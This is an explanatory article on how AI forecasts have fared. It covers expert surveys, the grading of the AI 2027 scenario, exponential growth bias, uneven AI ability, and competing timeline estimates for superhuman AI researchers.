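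| Elon Musk, 2019 | Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in one city in 2025 |

Simon and Newell were pioneers of AI, so their forecasts did not fail for lack of expertise. They had written programs that proved simple theorems, and they expected the same approach to work soon on harder problems. Chess needed vastly more computing power than they had. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by 1968. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about 60 years, but not until 1996.

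The 2016 forecast by Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, combined a claim about capability with a claim about jobs. AI has become good at finding particular problems in scans, but radiologists also choose which scans to do, discuss results with other doctors and deal with cases unlike those in the training data. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places. Hinton told the *New York Times* the same year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

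A prediction that a driverless ride service would exist somewhere by 2020 was correct, but predictions of huge fleets of self-driving cars were wrong. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix that year. A self-driving car has to handle rare situations as well as common ones, because one serious mistake can kill someone. Ford and Tesla had commercial reasons to announce early dates, so their statements are less informative than forecasts from people with nothing to sell.

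### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of when AI would match people, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put the date between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. If people give roughly the same waiting time in every decade, their predictions can't depend much on the evidence.

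The study also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore doesn't show that expertise is useless. Its sample was also unrepresentative, because people who expect human-level AI in 200 years have little reason to announce it.

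### How wording changes expert surveys

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking many researchers the same question, including those who have not spoken publicly. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts gave each outcome a 50% chance.

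| Survey | People who responded | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Forecasts for the two should be almost the same, but in the 2023 survey they were 69 years apart. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because the questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would choose to do. People may think of narrow problems when they read "task" and of whole human beings when they read "occupation".

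Forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a particular year. The second question produced later dates. Forecasts also varied with where researchers came from. In 2016, those from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74.

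The predicted date for every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The date for every occupation moved 26 years later between the first two surveys, then 48 years earlier in the third. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which probably changed many researchers' minds. The underlying trend in computing power had not changed nearly as much, so jumps of this size suggest that the earlier answers did not come from a careful reading of that trend.

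The surveys are more useful for nearer-term and more specific questions. In 2016 the median researcher expected that by 2026 AI would be able to write a high-school history essay that would get a good grade. Language models could arguably do this by 2023, so the forecast was about three years too late. The headline dates for human-level AI depend too much on how the question is worded to count as the field's considered opinion.

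### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to check because it makes many specific predictions. It tells a detailed story in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that measurable progress was happening at about 65% of the predicted pace.

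To get this figure, they first gave each measure a pace, where 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it is half as fast. Some measures were much closer to the scenario's pace than others.

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- It had the leading company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025. OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
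- It had companies worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model. But it grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their original graph, which contained an error.

They then combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. A simple average of the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but they thought this gave computing power too much weight. They therefore grouped the predictions by subject and combined the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%.

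An invented example shows why grouping lowers the result. Suppose seven predictions about computing power form one group and have a pace of 1, while eight others form four groups of two and have a pace of 0.5. The average of all 15 predictions is 0.73, but the average of the five groups is 0.6. Neither method is wrong, but grouping is more sensible if, as the authors believe, the main uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

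The lowest score, a pace of only 17%, was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Some readers took this to mean that AI's help with research had hardly grown. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, the forecasters explained that they had mainly revised their estimate of uplift at the starting point. According to the AI Futures Project, they had made the original estimate before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down.

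Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario has AI making research 1.3 times as fast at the start of a year and 1.6 times as fast at the end, but later estimates for those dates are 1.1 and 1.35. The speedup grew by 0.25, not far below the predicted 0.3. But the final figure is only 0.05 above the predicted starting point of 1.3, which is 17% of the predicted rise. The score of 17% therefore reflects a mistake about the size of the speedup much more than about its growth.

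In July 2026 the authors raised their overall estimate to about 75%, and in August they put it at 70–90%, depending on the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they had removed some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025. Removing the benchmark scores probably raised the average and removing computing power probably lowered it, so the change from 65% doesn't come only from faster progress.

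The scenario's descriptions of events also have a mixed record. It correctly described coding agents in 2025 as useful but unreliable. It put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors later estimated the real lead at zero to two months. For mid-2026, it described China combining its AI companies into a national effort, but the authors found no sign of this. They said their biggest quantitative error was about public attention to AI, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it.

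A pace below 100% doesn't by itself show that the authors were overconfident. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another member of the team, described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect reality to be slower than that four times out of five. Many readers nevertheless treated it as the authors' central prediction, perhaps because of its title. (Forecasts of when the later events might happen are still open, and the authors have since moved theirs both later and earlier.)

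### Do experts underrate test scores and overrate effects?

When experts have been wrong so far, they seem to have expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much change in work and society. A survey of 421 people at the end of 2024 is a good test of this pattern because it covered both. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value known at the time | Median forecast | Result |
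|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

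The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. These forecasters followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, so they were probably more willing to predict rapid gains than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. But those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others, which suggests that someone can predict next year's scores well without knowing when AI will match people.

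The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because the test was faulty. Epoch AI doubted this explanation, since earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. But if OpenAI's later audit is right, a model that wrote its own fixes could not be expected to score much above 84%, so the forecast of 88% was out of reach regardless of how fast AI improved.

Revenue is the clearest exception to the pattern. It measures what customers will pay for, and the forecasters expected about half of what the companies earned. Their starting figure was slightly out of date, but that doesn't explain the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake.

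Forecasts on the other questions about AI's effects had mixed results. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and it did. Forecasters correctly thought that OpenAI would probably raise its ratings for computer security and autonomy, but they overestimated public concern. Kokotajlo has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in his 2021 scenario.

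The pattern therefore holds only partly. General forecasters underestimated benchmark gains in 2021 and 2022, and some experts still underestimated them in late 2025, but people who followed AI closely were about right on average for 2025. Forecasters overestimated public attention to AI and underestimated its revenue, so forecasts of its effects on society have no single typical error. The evidence on jobs consists mostly of a few famous predictions, such as Hinton's, because hardly any scored forecasts cover jobs.

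Famous predictions are a biased sample of AI forecasts. We remember Hinton's prediction about radiologists because it was bold, came from a leading scientist and turned out to be wrong. Bold predictions of slow progress have also failed. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be 100 years before a computer beat people at the board game Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

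Publishing a full list of predictions and grading all of them avoids this bias. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts for the years since 2018. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This 48% success rate doesn't show whether the forecasts are well calibrated, because that depends on how likely its authors thought each one was. A success rate also depends on how safe the predictions are, so someone who makes only safe ones can easily score 95%.

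Grading also depends on how one treats forecasts that aren't due yet. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, argued that AI as capable as people could arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would become less important. Counting "on track" as correct would give the essay three out of four, although none of the three has come true yet.

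Only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved by mid-2025, and most of those were not about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100, so the results give little help in deciding whom to believe about the longer term. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

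## Why do people misjudge fast and uneven change?

People tend to underestimate steady percentage growth. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias and have studied it since the 1970s. The errors in their experiments are very large, but the bias explains less of AI forecasters' track record than one might expect.

### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a made-up pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

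The participants seemed to multiply, but by far too little. Their answers fitted a model in which people use less than a fifth of the true exponent. Using exactly a fifth would make the index grow by 22% a year and reach only about 400. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more of the series didn't improve their estimates. People did better when the series was reversed so that the numbers fell, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), though only about a quarter of those who saw numbers extrapolated correctly.

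Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that the famous 1975 experiment was flawed. One problem is that participants couldn't tell from five numbers how long the growth would last. A participant who expected the government to act on pollution would give a low answer even if they understood compounding.

Household finance avoids this problem because a loan's terms determine its interest rate. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays it in 12 monthly instalments of $108. The $296 of interest makes the rate look like about 30%, but it is about 50% a year because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, the economists Stango and Zinman found that the typical consumer underestimates a 50% rate by roughly 30 percentage points. Their 2009 paper, *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, also found that households with a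 stronger bias borrow more and save less, after allowing for many other differences between households. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the bias affects decisions outside the laboratory.

While COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to guess the number of cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes two follow-up experiments in which working out the growth step by step reduced the bias and increased support for social distancing.

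### Do doubling times help?

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of the problem matters. In March 2020 they asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 infections. Some students read that infections grew by 26% a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Some had to say how many people would be infected after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million infections. They were asked not to use calculators.

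| Description of growth | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Students who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

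Giving people doubling times instead of growth rates helped them with both questions. Many people can work out in their heads that something that doubles every three days will double ten times in thirty days, but hardly anyone can raise 1.26 to the power 30, which is the same calculation using a growth rate of 26% a day. Asking when a quantity would reach a given size, rather than how large it would be by a given date, helped even more. For AI, this suggests that "When will models complete year-long tasks?" is easier to answer well than "How long will the tasks be in three years?", and that a doubling time of 3.6 months is easier to use than a yearly growth rate of about 900%.

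Doubling times don't remove the bias, since two-thirds of the students who used them still underestimated the number of cases. Knowing about the bias didn't prevent it either.

### Does the bias explain experts' errors?

Researchers who follow AI usually see its growth on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor and exponential growth becomes a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) reports an experiment with 122 people, whose predictions were far too low on ordinary charts but close to correct on logarithmic ones. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) also found, in tests of 521 people, that a logarithmic scale reduced the bias, as did knowledge of mathematics.

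But logarithmic charts make other mistakes more likely. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 95 students in Vilnius saw the same invented epidemic on either a linear or a logarithmic chart. The table shows how many answered correctly.

| Task | Ordinary chart | Logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose most | 95% | 42% |
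| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which of two countries a third would resemble | 60% | 96% |

In one study, computer science students read logarithmic charts no better than language students did until both groups had a short lesson. An earlier study that it cites found that even professional ecologists read ordinary charts more accurately than logarithmic ones. On a logarithmic chart of METR's time horizons, the point halfway between 1 hour and 10 hours is about 3 hours, so a reader who takes it for 5.5 hours will misjudge what a model can do.

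Exponential growth bias can't explain most expert errors, because experts rarely extrapolate by intuition. Cotra's 2020 estimate of progress in algorithms and many forecasts of AI companies' 2025 revenue used compound growth rates that were too low. An expert who predicts a slowdown may be wrong about chips or training methods, which is a different mistake from misjudging how growth compounds.

The bias may still affect experts when they think about what a trend would mean in practice. Someone can correctly calculate that time horizons will be 64 times as long in two years, but a chart won't help them imagine what a company would do with such a system.

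### Uneven ability

We usually judge people's ability from small samples, and this works fairly well. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly order the right food for a café. AI systems don't follow this pattern, so one striking success or failure reveals much less about what else they can do.

People can misjudge what AI can do if they see the results of only one test. The podcaster Rob Wiblin gives an example in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined tasks from 44 professions, graders preferred the human expert's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. A person who saw only this result would think that AI could replace most professionals. On AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, the same model completed every part of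 a task only about 3% of the time, which would make AI seem useless to someone who saw nothing else. The tests differ in scoring as well as subject, since AI did the grading on GDPval and AA-Briefcase requires a complete result.

Around the time an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, another AI system was managing a café in Stockholm. It arranged electricity and broadband and hired two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, although many cafés run by people fail too.

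Each user therefore sees a different sample of AI's abilities. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of programming requests and 20% of requests to organise something. A programmer who uses it for code 90% of the time and for organising 10% of the time sees it succeed on 83% of requests. An event planner with the opposite mix sees it succeed on 27%. If the system then improves to 99% on programming and stays the same at organising, the programmer's success rate rises to 91%, while the planner's rises by less than one point. The two will disagree about how good AI is and how fast it is improving, even though both describe their own experience accurately.

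People also find it hard to tell which tasks suit AI. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better results. On another task, which the researchers had designed to be beyond the model, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The researchers called the uneven boundary between the tasks AI can and can't do well a "jagged technological frontier". The boundary has moved since GPT-4, but the café example suggests that it is still jagged.

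### Does a task stop counting once a machine can do it?

People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue began to win games against Garry Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had believed.

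When people judge AI by a list of tasks and remove each one as soon as AI can do it, progress looks slower than it is, because the list contains only tasks AI can't do, however short it gets.

Yet Hofstadter's change of mind was reasonable. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else, which supported his new view of chess. But it would be unreasonable to forget the original prediction. Someone who said that chess would take a century was wrong about the pace of progress, whatever chess turns out to require.

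Mathematics may be going through the same change. In July, Wiblin said he would assume AI was going to be superhuman at mathematics and pay more attention to messy tasks such as running a café. This was reasonable, since mathematical answers are easy to check. But he also said the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected had not happened, "at least not yet". Three months later, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once.

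### From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5

Opinion about artificial general intelligence (AGI) swung twice between early 2025 and mid-2026, and it changed much more than measurements of AI capabilities did. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

At the start of 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, many people in the field thought AGI was close. The crowd forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was July 2031. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many users were disappointed. A story spread in the media and universities that the model was a failure and progress had more or less stopped. In October Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work properly. By January 2026 the Metaculus forecast had moved to November 2033, which lengthened the expected wait from six and a half years to almost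 eight.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recorded on 29 January 2026, Wiblin set out the technical reasons for pessimism. Training models on mathematics and code had not made them much better at tasks like booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, which costs money every time someone asks a question. Training them by trial and reward also used computing power very inefficiently. Wiblin rejected the claim that GPT-5 had failed, and said he wasn't confident that the reasons for pessimism were right.

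By then opinion had begun to change. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, and in December tens of thousands of programmers said they could finally leave an AI agent to do substantial work. Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

Wiblin publicly corrected his January episode in a July episode, which his employer, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, posted on 4 August. He called the January episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He now expected AGI about a year sooner than before. He also withdrew much of his argument about thinking time, because Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at about 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks became longer.

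Measured progress did not stall, despite the disappointment. On the tasks METR used at the time, GPT-5's time horizon was 47% longer than that of o3, released less than four months earlier, which is almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time predicts. Opus 4.5's horizon was then twice as long as GPT-5's, but this apparent leap depends on the tasks used. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 77% longer than o3's, and Opus 4.5's was 50% longer than GPT-5's. The uncertainty intervals are too wide to tell which step was larger. The Epoch Capabilities Index also rose at a roughly steady rate throughout.

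GPT-5 may have seemed weak because its name led people to expect a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It did score 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index. But users compared it with the models they already had, and it scored only about 8 points above o1, which had come out eight months earlier. When companies release models more often, each one brings a smaller improvement, even if overall progress is just as fast. A fault on launch day also made GPT-5 seem less capable, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

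The enthusiasm for Opus 4.5 probably had a different cause. Wiblin suggests that models had become reliable enough at each step that handing over a whole task saved time. If a task has 50 steps, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% raises the chance of completing it from 36% to 61%. For a programmer who needs better than even odds, the tool goes from useless to useful, although the model has improved only slightly. So December's change of opinion partly reflected a real change in usefulness, which a steady capability index can hide.

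The longer forecasts of autumn 2025 were also based partly on reasons that still hold, especially AI's weakness at messy work. Many of the arguments for them were about whether progress could continue, and a trend that has held so far doesn't disprove a prediction that it will slow. The clearer error was to treat one disappointing release as evidence that progress had already stopped.

Wiblin's correction may itself need revising. He judged that Claude Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump on Anthropic's internal index and that progress then returned to its old rate, but he warned that this rested on two data points. In November, with data on more models, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 had been 1.9 times its earlier pace.

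### Amara's saying and the hype cycle

People often explain such swings by citing Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, who held that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run.

Expecting exponential growth to follow a straight line would produce this pattern of overestimating change at first and underestimating it later. Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, but an enthusiast expects it to rise by 8 units a year. After two years, the enthusiast expects 17 units, but the actual effect is 4. After eight years, the enthusiast expects 65 units, but the actual effect is 256. The Americans who estimated past coronavirus cases made the same two errors.

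Electric factories fit the saying well, because the first motors disappointed and the large gains came decades later, but other cases don't fit. Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years, which was too optimistic even over that long a period. Forecasts of AI's revenue and of many benchmark scores have been too pessimistic even over a single year. The saying also doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, so no one in 2026 can use it to determine whether people are still overestimating AI or have begun to underestimate it. Long-run underestimates also seem more common than they are because people remember the technologies that eventually succeeded.

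The hype cycle, which the research company Gartner introduced in 1995, turns a similar idea into a curve. Expectations of a technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what it is good for. Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place technologies on the curve each year.

Few technologies seem to go through the whole hype cycle. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts since 2000. Of the more than 200 technologies he found, only a handful had moved through the stages in order, and more than 50 had appeared for only a single year. Some may have returned under another name, so his count probably exaggerates the failures. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never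 recover. In 2013 Harro van Lente and colleagues compared press coverage of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the shape of the hype differed greatly.

Gartner put generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment" in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. Gartner was right about the mood, but expectations can fall while use grows quickly. By mid-2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was rising at an annual rate of 700%, according to Wiblin. A defender of the hype cycle could call this the recovery after the trough, but could also have explained a collapse in revenue by saying that AI was still in the trough. Gartner's estimates of how many years each technology needs to reach the plateau would be a fairer test of the hype cycle than the shape of its curve.

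### Who gains from which story?

Many people who describe AI's progress to the public benefit from describing it a certain way. Companies that need investors and staff gain from saying that great advances are near. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. But companies can also gain from playing down their progress, for example if they want to avoid regulation or have promised stricter safeguards once their models reach a certain level. Anthropic's public risk report in August made the company's acceleration sound further from a doubling than its private estimate did.

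Safety groups depend on donors and recruits who think the danger is urgent, and they may consider a late warning much worse than a false alarm. 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, made a widely watched video about *AI 2027*. Wiblin acknowledges that the excitement of early 2025 slightly exceeded what people believed. *AI 2027* itself depicts a superhuman programmer arriving about a year and a half earlier than its writers expected.

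Sceptical commentators also have audiences, and some have books to sell. Someone who has predicted for years that progress is about to stop will lose readers and reputation by changing sides. Academics whose methods have lost out to language models have another reason to stress the models' failures.

Journalists need something new to report, and steady progress doesn't give them that. Since every release falls a little above or below the trend, an editor can nearly always find evidence for a breakthrough or a slowdown. Reporters may also be too gentle with AI companies if they rely on them for interviews, or too harsh if they made their names by exposing the industry.

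Incentives can skew what people say about AI even when they are honest. People who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to join an AI company or a safety group, and people who think it is overrated are more likely to write about why. Their beliefs can come before the incentives, which then keep them from changing their minds. An incentive is therefore a reason to check a claim, not to reject it. Claims that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. One example is OpenAI's report that its agents, without help, fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks.

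## Why do informed forecasters disagree about the next few years?

Forecasters who have read the same evidence and have little to gain from a particular answer still give very different dates, so incentives can't explain all of the disagreement about AI. Some expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while others expect machines to outperform people only around the middle of the century or later. These dates differ partly because they refer to different events.

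### Which event, and under what conditions?

The table below compares five sources. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the newest, and the AI Futures Project published it on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The Metaculus dates are from 26 July, and the AI Impacts survey is from 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of scientists wrote for governments, gives a range of outcomes but no date.

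| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers replace the best human ones | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Not stated separately | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a conversation test, two exams and a video game | None | August 2028 |
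| Metaculus | One system passes a harder conversation test, writes programs and assembles a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel | The same | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
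| AI Impacts | Machines can do every occupation in the same way | The same | 2116 |
| International AI Safety Report | General progress by 2030 | None | Anything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration |

The same forecasters give different dates when they are asked about different events. Metaculus users put the harder of their two milestones, which requires a robot as well as capable software, four years after the easier one. The two dates from AI Impacts are even further apart.

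But different definitions explain only part of the spread. The AI Futures Project's second event and the expert panel's event both require AI to beat highly skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. The AI Futures Project's standard is probably higher, yet its members think AI has roughly an even chance of meeting it before 2028, while the panel's median date is 2050. That median applies only if the event happens before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, so the panel's overall estimate of the chance by 2050 is about 40%.

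Timing may explain a little of this gap, because the panel answered before October's mathematical results and METR's study of Anthropic. Members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates by one to three years in response to such evidence. A similar change would still leave the panel's dates about 20 years later than theirs, so most of the gap is real disagreement.

Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 55% chance in 2027 if nobody slows AI down and 15% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall chance is then 43%, so the forecaster could truthfully call the event likely without a slowdown and unlikely overall.

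Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists other events that people may mean by "timelines", including the first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Years could separate these from the first system with a given ability.

### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Roughly, a company has one when it would rather use only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR need not be good at law or at running a café. A second, broader milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which the project says could automate all white-collar work.

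Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI's contribution now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though most of the measures they graded in August were behind it. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Date of a SAR | Main weakness |
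|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from AI |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | People may overestimate the help |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from AI |
| Extend the growth in how much each capability-index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
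| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can sustain the feedback |
| The project's full model, filtered | February 2027 | Relies on runs the model considered very unlikely |

Research taste is the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. It gets a lot of attention because, on this view, companies still need human researchers mainly for their better ideas.

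The dates in the table agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so if METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The project's full model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about things like research taste and the usefulness of extra computing power. For the filtered model, the forecasters kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of those, a SAR arrives by February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months is slower than in a typical future that reaches 1.7 by November.

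Few simulated futures passed the first filter. In August, even Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the project, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When a noisy measurement gives an unlikely result, a forecaster should doubt the measurement as well as the forecast. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. The report would then raise the chance that the speed-up is real from 4% to 20%.

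The forecasters could plausibly reply that the 4% was a mistake. They are looking for errors in the model, though they call this analysis highly preliminary. But if the model was wrong enough to discount its 4%, its date of February 2027 deserves little weight too. The simple extrapolations don't have this problem, so late 2027 is better supported than early 2027. The team published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

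### Do changing medians show good updating?

Kokotajlo's median dates have moved later and then earlier again. The events he was forecasting also changed, so the dates in the table don't form a single series.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
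| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The first two medians come from Astral Codex Ten, which also reported that other team members had later dates.

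The change in December 2025 attracted the most attention. The team's new model predicted the automated coder for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034, according to 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Kokotajlo's own dates were earlier. He said at the time that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario (quoted in The Independent, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*).

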